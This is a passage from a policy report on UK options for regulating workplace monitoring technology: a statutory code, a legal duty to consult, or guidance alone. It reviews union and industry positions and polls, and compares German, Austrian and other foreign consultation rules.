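| Purpose and rationale | Say whether driver-facing cameras are for road safety, cheaper insurance or checking performance | Mostly restates data protection law |
| Transparency and understanding | Explain the tool in a short summary or team briefing as well as a privacy notice | Restates the duty to inform workers clearly, and adds advice on how |
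| Worker engagement and voice | Try a system with a group of workers and adjust it after hearing their views | Mostly new, since existing duties to consult are narrow |
| Fairness and equality | Check whether scores put part-time or disabled staff at a disadvantage | Restates the rules on fairness and discrimination, and adds a routine check |
| Necessity, proportionality and privacy | Use anonymised or combined figures to study overall productivity | Restates data protection law |
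| Human oversight and accountability | Have a manager look at the context before acting on a warning from the software, and let the worker appeal | Partly new, because the data protection safeguards cover only solely automated decisions |
| Dignity and wellbeing | Hold regular forums with staff representatives on workload, stress and autonomy | Builds on health and safety duties, but the forums are new |
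| Accuracy, reliability and review | Agree dates for reviewing the system and share the findings with representatives | Restates the duty to keep data accurate, and adds the joint review |

An employer that already complies with data protection and equality law would have little to change on transparency, fairness, necessity or purpose. The principles mostly add ways to involve staff as a group, such as pilots, forums and joint reviews. A code could not make these legal obligations, but it would give staff an official standard to cite when asking for them.

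Unfortunately, tribunals would have the least reason to consider the parts of the code that add the most. A tribunal deciding whether the insurer treated the claims handler fairly would want to know whether she had been told about the logging. It would probably care much less about whether the insurer held a regular forum on stress.

The principle on human oversight has a similar weakness. It would cover a manager who uses a software score to award bonuses or allocate shifts, which the safeguards on solely automated decisions do not. Unfair dismissal law already gives managers a reason to check the score before dismissing someone, so the principle would add most to smaller decisions, which are less likely to lead to a tribunal claim.

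### Why limb (b) workers would gain less

The government accepts that a code would do less for limb (b) workers because they can bring fewer types of claim. Suppose a delivery app tracks a rider with this status and offers her fewer jobs because her score has fallen. She could not claim unfair dismissal, even if she lost the work entirely. She could claim discrimination if, for example, the score penalised her for a disability, and the tribunal would then have to consider any relevant part of the code.

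A further obstacle, which the government does not mention, is that section 207A applies only to claims "by an employee". On that wording, a rider who won £20,000 for discrimination would still receive £20,000 even if the company had ignored all eight principles, while an employee who won the same claim could receive £25,000. Ministers could not fix this by adding to the list of claims, because the restriction concerns who brings the claim.

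### Why a code is slow to change, and comes with guidance

To revise a code, ministers normally have to repeat the whole procedure, including approval by both Houses. A quicker route lets a change go ahead unless either House objects within 40 days. Ministers can use it only to bring a code into line with new legislation, so they could not use it to respond to a new kind of monitoring tool.

The code on dismissal and re-engagement, which ministers issued under the same power, took almost 18 months to go from published draft to coming into force. BEIS, the business department at the time, consulted on the draft in *Statutory Code of Practice on Dismissal and Re-engagement* (2023), published on 24 January 2023. The government responded to the comments in February 2024, and *The Code of Practice (Dismissal and Re-engagement) Order 2024* (2024) brought the code into force on 18 July. If ministers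 published a draft monitoring code in January 2027 and it took as long, it would come into force in mid-2028.

Ministers plan to withdraw that code in March 2027, when new legislation takes effect, but the revised version is not due until the summer. The law firm Withers' *Fire And Rehire* (2026) calls this odd, since there will apparently be no code for several months.

This is why the government would keep a monitoring code general and put the detail in non-statutory guidance, which it could update without Parliament. The guidance could cover each stage of using a tool, from purchase to regular audits, with case studies and worked examples. If suppliers began selling software that claimed to detect boredom from a webcam, officials could add an example within weeks.

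The drawback is that employers would have more to read. An employer that uses a productivity score might need to check the monitoring code, its guidance, the Acas disciplinary code, the ICO's advice on monitoring and the ICO's planned code on AI and automated decisions. The government admits that another code could make the rules harder to follow. A large employer could pay a lawyer to reconcile these documents, but a café owner with a new till probably would not read them all.

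### What happened to the code on fire and rehire

Fire and rehire means dismissing employees and offering them their jobs back on new terms, usually because they have refused a change such as lower pay. P&O Ferries drew wide criticism in 2022 for a variation of the practice, dismissing staff and bringing in other people on worse terms. The Conservative government of the time responded with a code of practice.

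The UK government's *Code of practice on dismissal and re-engagement* (2024) told employers to share information, consult staff, contact Acas before raising the possibility of fire and rehire, and treat dismissal as a last resort. The code did not ban the practice or create a new claim, but tribunals could adjust awards by up to 25%. For many employers it may only have restated best practice, according to the Law Society of Scotland's *A re statement of best practice*.

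Even before the code took effect, people doubted that 25% would deter employers, according to the law firm Browne Jacobson's *Fire and re-hire* (2024). Ministers later extended the adjustment to protective awards in redundancy cases. According to another legal briefing, Baker McKenzie's *New power to adjust protective award compensation by up to 25%*, this extension began on 20 January 2025 and also covers any other applicable code. The government could combine options A and B similarly. If Parliament created a claim for failing to consult over monitoring, ministers could add it to the list, and tribunals could award more against employers that had also ignored a qualifying code.

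Labour had already decided that the code was not enough when it came into force on 18 July 2024. That day, in the Department for Business and Trade's *Update on the Code of Practice on Dismissal and Re-engagement* (2024), the new ministers promised a stronger version once they had legislated. Under the Employment Rights Act 2025, it will be automatically unfair to dismiss someone to impose certain changes, such as a pay cut, unless the employer has severe financial difficulties. These rules are due to start in March 2027.

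Labour had committed itself to restricting fire and rehire before anyone could see how the code worked, so Parliament was not responding to a failed trial of the code when it legislated. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *“Fire And Rehire” Law Delayed As Response To Consultation Published* (2026) finds no real evidence that many employers were breaking the code. The episode is better evidence of what Labour thought of codes than of how employers respond to them.

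But it raises a difficulty for Option A. A monitoring code would reach tribunals less often than the fire and rehire code, which Labour already considered too weak. Fire and rehire involves dismissing people, many of whom can then bring a claim in which a tribunal considers the code, whereas most monitoring leads to no dismissal.

The new Act has not made the fire-and-rehire code redundant. The draft revision runs to 34 pages. According to DLA Piper, it says employers should start consulting while they can still change or withdraw their plans, and should explain any refusal to share information. A monitoring code could be just as specific about consultation and leave only the technical detail to guidance.

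### Guidance on its own

Under Option C, the government would publish guidance without a code. It could do this without a vote in Parliament and could revise the text at any time. The guidance could include a checklist of legal requirements, simple toolkits for small firms and examples for particular industries, so that a haulage company could go straight to the advice on driver-facing cameras.

The government also asks whether the guidance should be for workers, unions and technology suppliers as well as employers. Including suppliers would be sensible, since employers depend on them to explain how a score works. Guidance could also cover people of any employment status, although the government expects some companies to see extra engagement with remote or platform workers as a cost and do only what the law requires.

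This option would create the least work for employers, and it could help those that want to behave well but do not know how. It would do little about an employer that hides keystroke logging because it expects staff to object, and that employer's staff would have no new remedy.

How much guidance could achieve depends on why employers fall short. The government believes that many are unsure how the law applies, but gives no figures. The ICO's guidance on monitoring has advised employers to seek workers' views since October 2023, yet ministers were still considering intervening in 2026. New guidance would cover employment relations as well as data protection, which might make it more useful to managers, but it would still rely on employers acting voluntarily.

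The government suggests that guidance could be a first stage. Employers would try out the recommended practices, and officials would use the results to decide whether to legislate and what a law should contain. For example, before Parliament had to define a "significant" change, officials could find out which software updates staff wanted to discuss.

For this to work, the government would need to know how many employers consult staff now and ask comparable employers again later. It proposes no such survey, no date for a review and no result that would lead to legislation. Without a deadline, it could easily never move beyond the first stage. Employers that follow guidance are also probably the ones most willing to consult, so officials could learn from them how to run a good consultation, but not how a reluctant employer would respond to a legal duty.

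### The three options compared

| | Option A: code with guidance | Option B: duty to consult and negotiate | Option C: guidance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Tribunals and courts consider it in other cases, but a breach alone gives no claim | Employers must consult, and under the stronger model negotiate | None of its own |
| Who can enforce it | Nobody directly; workers can rely on it in another claim, but only employees can receive the increase | Workers or their representatives, through a tribunal | Nobody |
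| Speed | Needs approval by both Houses; the 2024 code took almost 18 months | Needs a new Act, so probably the slowest | Fastest, with no vote in Parliament |
| Burden on employers | Moderate: another set of standards to follow, and a possible cost if they lose a case | Highest, especially for small firms and frequent updates | Lowest |

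## Who supports the duty, who opposes it, and how good are their arguments?

Trade unions want a legal duty to consult and negotiate over monitoring technology, and the technology industry does not. Most other employers' groups have not yet said publicly which option they prefer. Unions and the technology industry both argue with more confidence than their published evidence supports, especially about how often employers already consult staff and what a duty would cost those that don't.

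### Where the organisations stand

The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the national federation of trade unions, responded to the government on 28 September 2026. The TUC starts from Labour's 2024 commitment and quotes more of it than ministers do in their foreword. In the fuller passage, Labour calls consultation and negotiation a minimum and promises not to override existing collective agreements on surveillance. For example, a union that had already negotiated a ban on covert cameras would keep it.

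The TUC has wanted a duty of this kind for years. Its *Written Evidence by the Trades Union Congress (HRW0055)* (2023), submitted to Parliament, proposed a statutory duty for employers to consult before introducing new technology, and a say for workers when employers develop, buy and review algorithmic systems. A year later the TUC published a draft bill, written with a Cambridge University research centre and a group of barristers. The duty in that bill was narrower, because employers would have had to consult unions only on "high risk" and intrusive forms of AI, according to the TUC's *UK is losing race against time to regulate AI in the workplace*.

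The Communication Workers Union (CWU) strongly supports Option B. According to a summary from its Eastern No5 Branch, the union accepts a statutory code only as a supplement to a duty and considers guidance alone inadequate. It wants employers to consult before they finalise a purchase, and to show unions their data protection and equality impact assessments. It also wants workers to have ownership interests in data about them, and to share in productivity gains through better pay or shorter hours. Option B would not meet either of these last two demands, though unions could raise both in negotiations. The CWU says it pressed Labour on workplace surveillance before the 2024 election, so it is partly defending a promise it lobbied for.

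Other unions have called for similar laws. The shopworkers' union Usdaw wanted the law to require employers to consult on new technology and assess its effects on equality, according to the Future of Work Hub's *Understanding tech and automation shaping the future of work*. The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a centre-left think tank, also supports new rights. Its *Negotiating the future of work surveillance* describes Labour's commitment as significant because current law gives workers little scope to influence decisions about monitoring.

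On the other side, techUK wants only non-statutory guidance. It briefed officials and attended a roundtable with the two ministers who signed the foreword to the consultation paper. In its July briefing, the BRC, which represents retailers, calls Option B the most burdensome for employers but does not choose between the options. It then arranged a call between retailers and officials on 8 September. The BRC's *HR Technical Call* lists "preferred proposal and policy outcome" on the agenda.

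The CBI, which represents businesses across the economy, invited members to shape its response in *Tell us how new workplace monitoring rules could affect your business* (2026), but took no position there. The Federation of Small Businesses, Make UK and the British Chambers of Commerce do not appear to have published responses. The CWU expects businesses to oppose the duty, and it is probably right, but the most detailed public case against the duty comes from a trade association for technology companies. Companies that sell monitoring software have an interest in quick sales that a warehouse operator may not share.

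Employment lawyers have mostly explained the options without backing one. Birketts' *New rules for workplace monitoring* describes Option B as the most significant of the three. Two briefings on Mondaq give employers rather different impressions of how close change is. One, also called *Make Work Pay*, treats the consultation paper as an early indicator of where regulation is going. In the other, an employment lawyer says employers should do "Nothing" now, then suggests that they review the tools they already use. The second is closer to the government's stated position, since ministers have not ruled out leaving the law alone.

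### Does existing law already do enough?

techUK's main objection is that employers already operate under a comprehensive set of laws. It lists data protection, equality, employment, health and safety and human rights law, together with the ICO's guidance and its planned code on AI. A further duty, it argues, could overlap or conflict with these.

The list of existing laws is accurate, but it doesn't address the unions' complaint, because those laws rarely give the workforce a collective say before an employer buys a tool. techUK seems to accept this, since it says businesses should engage workers "where possible" but need the freedom to choose how. That freedom would let a company announce a tool by email without consulting staff. The disagreement is therefore over whether staff should have a right to be heard.

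Unions also argue that, in practice, employers leave workers out of decisions about technology. The TUC cites a 2020 survey of 7,500 members of the union Prospect, in which more than 70% had "no confidence" in how their employers involved them in such decisions. The survey is decent evidence that many Prospect members felt ignored in 2020, but much weaker evidence about British employers in 2026. It covered only one union, asked about technology in general rather than monitoring in particular, and predates the ICO's monitoring guidance by three years.

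More recent support rests on weaker evidence. TUC Cymru, the TUC's Welsh body, reported in November 2026 that employers often exclude workers from decisions about AI. According to Shipton's *Employees must have a say before AI is introduced to workplaces*, the report followed a workshop with about 20 union representatives. A workshop of that size can identify problems but can't show how common they are.

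techUK's published case has the opposite gap. It describes what the law requires and gives no figures on how many employers comply. The order against Serco Leisure shows that a large employer can run an unlawful system for years, although one case says little about the rest.

The CWU's demand for impact assessments would make the new duty a way to enforce the existing rules, which is the obvious remedy if many employers are breaking them. At present, an insurer can file away a poor assessment of its keystroke logger because the law does not require it to show the document to staff. If it had to give the assessment to representatives, 300 people would have a reason to check whether it had considered a less intrusive option, and some of them would know about the log-on records that make keystroke logging unnecessary.

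This also weakens the complaint about overlap. The employer would be using a document it already had to write, and Parliament could let one consultation satisfy the new duty and the older ones on data protection and health and safety. techUK is right that Parliament would have to write this into the legislation, because otherwise an employer might have to consult staff about the same camera three times under three sets of rules.

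### Would a duty delay useful technology or prevent expensive mistakes?

techUK expects a duty to add "significant friction" and to deter investment, particularly by smaller employers. Its best examples of what Britain might lose concern safety, such as check-in systems and location data that bring help to a lone worker in trouble. It adds that 97% of lorry and van drivers in the UK said technological advances made them feel safer at work.

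As techUK reports it, the 97% figure is about technology in general, which could include automatic braking as well as a camera pointed at the driver. More importantly, if nearly all drivers like a device, their employer should have little trouble consulting them about it. The longest arguments would be over tools that staff dislike, such as a score that penalises people for lifting heavy boxes. But if the law required at least 30 days of talks in every case, even a care company whose night staff had asked for an alarm would have to wait a month to give them one. Parliament could avoid that delay by letting staff representatives agree to a shorter period.

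Nobody in this debate has published an estimate of what the duty would cost. The BRC's description of Option B as the most burdensome only ranks it against two options that would not compel employers to consult at all. A rough example at least shows which costs matter. Suppose the warehouse's four elected representatives each spend 12 hours in meetings, at £13.75 an hour:

4 × 12 × £13.75 = £660

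Managers' time and legal advice would add more, probably several times as much. If the scoring software would save the company £2,000 a week and the talks delayed it by six weeks, the delay would cost £12,000, far more than the representatives' wages. techUK's argument therefore depends mainly on how much the technology is worth to the employer and how long the talks take.

The unions dispute the first of these. The CWU says the promised productivity gains often fail to appear, while stress, sickness absence and staff turnover cost employers money. Research partly supports this, since studies find that monitoring does not improve performance on average. If the warehouse's score saves no money, the employer loses no savings by delaying it for six weeks. But those studies mostly concern monitoring in the ordinary sense. The government's definition may also cover scheduling and payroll software,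 which the studies don't show to be useless.

The TUC adds that employers who leave workers out lose their expertise as well as their trust. The CIPD's evidence to Parliament helps explain how this could happen, although the professional body was not arguing for a duty. It suggests that an employer may be measuring the wrong things, or that workers may accept monitoring if human resources staff can see the data but their line managers cannot. Restricting access is a small change, but a manager who had never asked would not know that it would help. In a CIPD survey, 73% of employees thought monitoring technology would damage trust. The CIPD also describes monitoring that worked at a printer company, where operators wear a device at least once a year to check that they are lifting boxes safely.

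Even some people who sell the technology want limits on its use. Mark Banfield, chief revenue officer at the software company TeamViewer, told ITPro that the most useful tools find slow applications and unreliable devices, and that employers shouldn't use them to track productivity or location. Staff would probably welcome help with faulty laptops, but they might still want the restriction in writing, because a manager could use the same records to see who was away from their desk.

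These examples make it plausible that early talks would prevent some mistakes, but they do not show how often. An employer can get the same advice by consulting voluntarily, so the case for making consultation compulsory rests on employers that would not otherwise consult their staff.

### Is consultation worth much without a veto?

Under Option B, an employer could usually go ahead with monitoring whatever objections staff raised. Serco says it engaged with staff before introducing fingerprint and face scans, but the regulator still found the system unlawful. A sceptic could conclude that consultation mostly gives employers evidence that they listened to staff.

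The CWU's answer is to hold the talks before the employer signs a contract. Suppose the warehouse has signed a three-year contract for scoring software at £50,000 a year. If representatives then persuade managers that the score is unfair, dropping the software could waste up to £150,000. If managers heard the same argument before signing, they could choose another supplier at much lower cost.

Talks can also start too early. If the company consults before it has looked at any products, it can't tell representatives how the score treats heavy items or broken scanners. Consultation is probably most useful once the company has a shortlist and can ask each supplier the questions that staff raise. The CWU's wording, which refers to consultation before employers finalise procurement or deployment decisions, would allow that. But it would also allow a company to wait until the day before it signed,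 so a law would need to set a minimum period.

IPPR would give unions more leverage by a different route. Professional Security, a trade publication, reports that the think tank wants consultation rights modelled on redundancy law, backed by tribunal claims and financial penalties, and wants surveillance to become a statutory subject of collective bargaining. Under the second change, an employer ordered by the Central Arbitration Committee to recognise a union would have to bargain over monitoring as well as pay, hours and holidays. The union could then, for instance, accept vehicle tracking in return for a shorter working week.

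Bargaining rights would not help people in workplaces without a recognised union, who may need help most. IPPR's *Black employees are at highest risk of being targeted by worker surveillance* (2025) finds higher risks for employees who have little autonomy, work in low-skilled jobs or lack union representation, and says Black workers may face a significantly greater risk than others. These findings support IPPR's decision to propose consultation rights as well as bargaining rights. They also count against limiting the duty to employers with a recognised union, one of the versions the government has asked about.

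### A right to challenge the decision

In *Labour’s workplace AI rules need a worker challenge right*, published on LabourList, a news and comment site for Labour supporters, Tsipursky (2026) argues that telling workers about a system does not help them much if they can't correct its mistakes. The proposed right to challenge would apply whenever automated monitoring or decision support could affect someone's pay, hours, promotion, discipline or access to work.

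Suppose a warehouse picker's scanner breaks for two hours and the software records the time as idle. Her score falls, and a manager who uses the scores to write the rota gives her Saturday shifts to someone else. Under Tsipursky's proposal, the company would already have told her in plain English what the software measured and which decisions it could influence. When she complained, the company would have to preserve the scanner data and a record of the manager's part in the decision. The picker would keep her shifts while a named person with the power to change the outcome reviewed the case.

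If she won the review, the company would have to correct the original score and everything based on it, including her rota and performance record. Her union or elected representatives would receive anonymised summaries of such cases, so they could see whether broken scanners were causing other people to lose shifts too.

Data protection law would probably not help her as much. Its right to contest a decision applies only when the decision is solely automated and has significant effects, and here a manager wrote the rota. Tsipursky's proposal would cover her because it includes software that only advises managers. Its coverage would also depend on who controls the work in practice rather than on employment status, so it could include freelancers and platform workers whom Option B might leave out.

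The proposal has drawbacks, and Tsipursky does not estimate how large they are. A company would have to store more data about its staff, for longer, in case somebody complained. Pausing decisions could be awkward if the dispute concerned an employee accused of copying customer records. Tsipursky would make the pause stronger as the potential harm grows, but dismissal harms an employee badly even when the accusation is true, so a law would need exceptions. Tsipursky also gives no evidence from workplaces that have tried the proposal.

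A right of challenge complements consultation because the two deal with problems at different times. Representatives could ask beforehand how the software treats a broken scanner. They could not foresee every fault, but individual complaints would catch some of the rest. ITPro reported that the Brazilian bank Itaú laid off hundreds of employees after quietly tracking their devices. A duty to consult would have revealed the tracking before anyone lost a job, and a right of challenge would have let each employee dispute what the records meant.

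Unions have long wanted a way to challenge monitoring as well as consultation on it. Prospect's 2022 guidance for its members listed challenge alongside consultation, negotiation and organising, Computer Weekly reported, and the CWU now asks for clear routes for challenge and redress. The government could put a challenge procedure in a code, but would need legislation to make it a right.

### Does guidance suit technology that keeps changing?

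techUK argues that legislation could quickly become outdated, whereas officials can revise guidance as new tools appear. It thinks employers lack a single explanation of the law rather than more law. The BRC agrees that guidance would adapt more easily.

This argument is strong against detailed rules on particular tools but weaker against a duty to consult, because the consultation procedure does not depend on how the technology works. Redundancy law requires the same consultation whether jobs are lost to software or a factory closure. The definition of which tools trigger consultation could still become outdated.

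techUK and the TUC are closer than they sound on which systems the duty should cover. techUK wants policy to separate high-risk systems from routine ones, and the TUC's 2024 bill applied its duty to consult only to high-risk and intrusive AI. They would no doubt disagree about whether scheduling software is high-risk. But limiting the duty to high-risk tools would meet part of techUK's objection while giving unions the legally binding duty they want. Guidance could explain the borderline cases and be updated as needed.

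If the government only issues guidance, employers can ignore it. The BRC concedes in its briefing that there would be "little incentive for rogue employers to change their approach". This concession carries some weight because the BRC represents employers. Guidance could still help employers that are merely confused about the law, but neither techUK nor the CWU has published figures on how many are.

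### What polls say about changing the law

The poll closest to Option B is several years old, and the TUC, which supports the duty, paid for it. The research company BritainThinks surveyed 2,209 workers in England and Wales in December 2021. According to ITPro's *Employee surveillance tech risks “spiralling out of control”, TUC warns*, 82% supported "a legal requirement to consult before introducing monitoring", up from 75% in 2020. The other polls in the table measured attitudes to monitoring or support for some other rule.

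| Poll | Sponsor | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BritainThinks, December 2021 | TUC | 2,209 workers in England and Wales | A legal requirement to consult before introducing monitoring | 82% in favour |
| Opinium, late 2021 | Prospect | 2,424 UK workers | Webcams to monitor remote workers | 52% would ban them, 28% would regulate them heavily |
| Research published October 2023 | ICO | UK public | Being monitored by an employer | 70% would find it intrusive |
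| CMI, 2025 | Professional body for managers | UK managers | Monitoring employees | 53% in favour, 42% against |
| Owl Labs, 2026 | Vendor of meeting equipment | Employees | A legal requirement to disclose AI monitoring | 82% in favour |

The two 82% results are easy to confuse. TechRadar reports that the employees in the Owl Labs survey wanted the law to make employers disclose AI monitoring. An employer could do that by email, without any discussion. British data protection law already requires employers to tell workers about monitoring in nearly all cases, so many of these employees may have been asking for a right they already had.

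The TUC's result is more relevant, but it is still little help in deciding how to design a duty. In ITPro's summary, the question does not mention unions, elected representatives or negotiation, so people could agree with it whether they wanted a staff questionnaire or a month of formal talks. The summary also doesn't mention any drawback, such as a delay to software that would make the job easier, and most people will say yes to being asked their opinion when there appears to be no downside.

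Infosecurity Magazine's *One in Three Workers Monitored by Their Employers* reports that 80% of respondents to the Opinium poll wanted a ban or heavy regulation of webcams used to watch remote workers. The poll doesn't show whether they feel as strongly about other monitoring, such as door badges. The CMI poll found that managers view monitoring more favourably, but a manager who supports monitoring might also support consulting staff first.

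A better poll would describe all three options neutrally, mention the likely delay as well as the likely protection, and ask workers and employers the same question. On the available evidence, most workers probably like the idea of a legal right to be consulted, but nobody knows how many would still choose it over a code once they knew what each involved.

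## What happens in countries where employers must already consult?

Several countries already restrict how employers introduce monitoring technology, and some give workers more power than the UK government has suggested. If the company that wants to score its warehouse pickers were operating in Sydney, it would have to give them 14 days' notice and could then start. In France, it would have to consult an elected committee and wait for its opinion, but could then ignore it. In Germany, it would need the agreement of an elected works council or, failing that, a decision from a conciliation committee. In Austria, if the score affected human dignity, the works council could refuse and nobody could overrule it.

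Option B would fall between the French and German systems. The employer would have to negotiate with a view to agreement, which French law does not require, but could usually go ahead without it.

| Rule | Trigger | Who receives information or gives views | Can they stop the tool? | If the employer breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 87(1) no. 6 | Introducing or using technology that can monitor identifiable staff | Works council | Yes, unless a conciliation committee overrules it | A court can block or suspend the tool |
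| Austria, section 96 | Control systems that affect human dignity | Works council | Yes | Using the system is unlawful |
| France, Labour Code | New technology or a means of monitoring staff, in companies with at least 50 employees | Elected social and economic committee | No, but they can delay it | A court can suspend the tool |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(7) | High-risk AI at work, from 2 December 2027 | Workers' representatives and affected workers | No | Fines |
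| EU Platform Work Directive | Introducing or substantially changing automated monitoring or decision systems | Platform workers' representatives | No | National law decides |
| New South Wales | Camera, computer or tracking surveillance | Each employee | No | Criminal fine |
| Victoria (proposed) | Introducing or changing workplace surveillance | Employees | No such power proposed | Not settled |

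### Germany: any tool that can monitor

A German works council is a body that employees elect to represent everyone at a workplace, whether or not they belong to a union. The *Works Constitution Act* (2001), as translated on Gesetze im Internet, allows staff to elect one in any workplace that normally has at least five permanent employees. If nobody organises an election, the workplace has no council. Where there is a council, the employer pays its costs.

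Section 87(1) no. 6 of the Act covers the introduction and use of "technical devices designed to monitor the behaviour or performance" of employees, in the law firm Luther's translation. The council has a right of co-determination here, so the employer can act only if the council agrees, according to *German Works Council Constitution Act*, Business Location Center's guide for investors.

The courts interpret "designed to monitor" broadly, applying it to any technology capable of monitoring. In the best-known example, an employer had moved its attendance records from paper to Microsoft Excel, and its works council asked the courts to stop it from entering codes for staff absences and attendance without consent. Two lower courts largely agreed with the council. The employer then sought permission to appeal, arguing that everyday software that only makes adding up easier should fall below some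 minimum threshold.

The Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) refused permission to appeal because it considered the answer obvious. It held in *1 ABN 36/18* (2018) that a system is designed to monitor if it collects and records data about the behaviour or performance of identifiable workers, whether or not the employer intends to analyse the data. The court reasoned that the rule exists to protect workers' personal rights, and that recorded data can be used for monitoring whatever software holds them. A minimum threshold would defeat that purpose. The law firm FGvW concludes that the sum function alone is enough to bring Excel within the rule.

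In a 2024 case, the court went further and treated a headset system as monitoring technology because managers could listen in on shop staff talking to each other. It did so even though nobody recorded the conversations and the company did not assign headsets to particular people. The works council that brought the case still lost. According to SHRM, an American association for human resources professionals, the court ruled that a local council was the wrong body to decide a matter that affected several sites.

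The court has good reason to ignore the employer's intentions. The British warehouse could turn its existing scanner logs into a score without new equipment, so a rule that applied only once managers admitted to monitoring would often apply too late. But the German test covers a lot of software. Ius Laboris, an alliance of employment law firms, reports that 80% of IT applications, including the Outlook calendar, can reveal something about their users' performance or behaviour. If that figure is even roughly right, a German employer with a works council needs the council's agreement for most of the programs it runs.

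The UK government's definition of monitoring technology is about as broad as Germany's. The German cases suggest that UK judges would not narrow it, at least if the Act's stated purpose were to protect workers from intrusion. Parliament would therefore have to write any exemption for ordinary office software into the Act.

### When ChatGPT falls outside the rule

The German rule has a limit, which the Hamburg Labour Court applied on 16 January 2024. A global medical technology manufacturer had published guidelines that let staff use ChatGPT at work. Use was voluntary, and staff needed private accounts that they paid for themselves (Fingerle and Schubert, 2024). The works council asked for an urgent order to ban ChatGPT and similar tools and to remove the guidelines from the company's intranet.

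The court refused the urgent application. According to the law firm Bird & Bird, it saw no risk of surveillance because employees used the tool voluntarily and only through a web browser. Other courts need not follow this lower-court decision, and it does not exempt chatbots in general. If the company had bought accounts for its staff and could see what each person typed, the Excel ruling would support the opposite result.

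A chatbot can also become a monitoring tool after the employer has adopted it. According to *Künstliche Intelligenz darf unterstützen, aber nicht ausspionieren* (2026), from the Austrian trade union federation ÖGB, a new feature from the AI company Anthropic called Smart Reports lets businesses analyse how their employees use AI, including which uses count as inefficient or private. Under some settings, the reports can identify individuals. An insurer that introduced the software to help staff draft letters could gain a way to assess those staff without buying anything new.

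A British Act could borrow the idea of access from the Hamburg case and define the technology it covers by whether the employer can obtain data about identifiable workers. That would exclude an employee's private account but still include payroll software, so it would solve only part of the problem. It would also help with updates, because switching on individual reports would give the employer access it did not have before, and Parliament could specify that this counts as a "significant change".

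### How a neutral chair breaks a deadlock

If a German employer and its works council cannot agree, either side can take the matter to a conciliation committee. Each side appoints the same number of members, and they agree on a neutral chair or ask a labour court to appoint one. The members first vote without the chair. If that produces no majority, they discuss the matter again and the chair votes too. The committee's decision takes the place of an agreement, although a court can overturn it if the committee went beyond its powers.

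German works councils can stop an employer from introducing monitoring technology on its own, but they can't necessarily keep it out for good. If a works council refuses to let a warehouse issue warnings based on a monitoring score, the conciliation committee that settles such disputes might let managers use the score to plan how many pickers each shift needs, but not against individuals.

None of the UK government's suggested responses to an objection includes binding arbitration. Acas mediators could not impose a compromise, and requiring agreement in high-risk cases could leave the two sides deadlocked. Binding arbitration would give representatives real influence over a high-risk tool without letting them block it indefinitely. The Central Arbitration Committee would be an obvious choice of arbitrator, though Parliament would have to give it the power.

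If an employer ignores the German procedure, the works council can ask a labour court to stop it from launching a tool or to suspend one already in use, according to *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a checklist from the law firm Covington. A court may also find that employees did not have to follow instructions based on the system. For the British warehouse, a similar rule would settle one question that Option B leaves open, because warnings based on an unlawfully introduced score would probably have no effect.

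Covington also notes that the council's rights apply to monitoring tools that the employer introduced before the council existed. A new council can demand negotiations over an old system, which staff mostly could not do under Option B.

Consultation takes time. Covington warns that conciliation often causes substantial delays, and Luther complains that some works councils obstruct projects just to exercise their rights. Both firms describe the problem from the employer's side, and neither gives figures for how long a typical software negotiation takes.

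### The trouble with updates

Section 87 covers the use of monitoring technology as well as its introduction, so an employer may need another agreement when an update changes how a program monitors people. Many large German companies handle this with a framework agreement between the employer and works council that sets out in advance which kinds of update need discussion.

A separate part of the Act, section 94(2), covers changes that do not alter what a tool records. It requires the works council's agreement to general principles for assessing staff, and Covington lists AI-based assessment among them. If a supplier reduced the credit pickers received for heavy items, the scanner would collect the same data as before, but the company would probably need the council's agreement to the new way of judging performance. Britain could use section 94(2) as a model for covering such changes.

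In July 2026, Germany's governing coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats promised that companies could introduce software and updates more simply and quickly than under the current system, "in line with" works councils' rights. The government's *Ein Programm für Aufschwung und Beschäftigung* (2026) asked employers and unions to propose changes. The plan did not include a draft law, and the law firm Orrick, in *German Government Reform Package* (2026), expected legislation only in the medium term.

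German employers want to narrow the co-determination rule. Südwesttextil's *Betriebliche Mitbestimmung modernisieren*, from a regional employers' association, proposes that co-determination should apply only where an employer actually uses a tool for monitoring and the monitoring is more than trivial. Works councils would have two weeks to give a first reasoned response, and employers could act provisionally in emergencies. The president of the national employers' confederation also wants companies to be able to make urgent decisions before a conciliation committee rules. Germany's largest industrial union has promised "bitter resistance" to any cut in works councils' rights, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *IG Metall* (2026).

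The deadline is a better idea than the narrower trigger. A test of actual use would exempt the attendance spreadsheet, but it would also exempt detailed activity logs until a manager decided to analyse them, and staff might not find out when that happened. A two-week limit on the first response would reduce delay without exempting any tools. Two weeks could be too short for a complicated system, but the limit applies only to the first response.

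German employers have so far waited in vain for a change to works councils' rights over software. dpa-AFX's *Industrie will Blockmodell bei Altersteilzeit erhalten* (2026) reported on 6 November that unions and employers in several industries had sent the government their proposals. It listed energy prices and bureaucracy among the subjects, but not software. Five days later, dpa-AFX's *Kritik an Schweitzers Reformplänen für Arbeitsmarkt* (2026) described a draft labour law on fixed-term contracts, Sunday work and dismissal of high earners, but mentioned no change to works councils' rights over software.

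The German debate gives some support to techUK's worry about constant consultation. Germany's government has promised faster updates even though it includes the Social Democrats, who have close ties to the unions, which suggests that the complaints come from more than a few managers. But the rule German employers are complaining about combines a very broad definition with a need for agreement. Option B would usually leave the final decision to the employer, so each round of talks should be shorter. The number of rounds would depend on how Parliament defined monitoring technology and significant changes, and Germany's broad definition is a poor model for that.

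### Austria: a stronger veto over fewer tools

Austria requires the works council's agreement only for control systems that affect human dignity. The Austrian trade union federation gives the examples of video surveillance, GPS tracking and recording work performance through the equipment people use. The insurer's keystroke logger and the warehouse's score would very likely need the council's agreement. A simple record of when people arrive would be less likely to need it.

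In Austria, an employer cannot lawfully use the monitoring system without a signed agreement with the works council, according to Eurofound's *Austria* (2023). No conciliation committee can impose an agreement. In a workplace without a works council, the employer needs the consent of each affected employee.

This approach would suit the UK government's idea of limiting the duty to high-risk tools. "Human dignity" is a vague test, but it concerns how monitoring affects people, whereas the German test depends mainly on what a device can record. An Act could keep the principle and list examples, so that a café owner would know whether the duty covered a till.

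Asking each worker for consent, the fallback for workplaces without a council, would work less well in Britain, where the ICO rarely accepts workers' consent as a basis for monitoring. It would also be impractical if, for example, a warehouse wanted to compare the scores of 200 pickers and 13 of them had not agreed to be scored.

### France: consultation comes before the pilot

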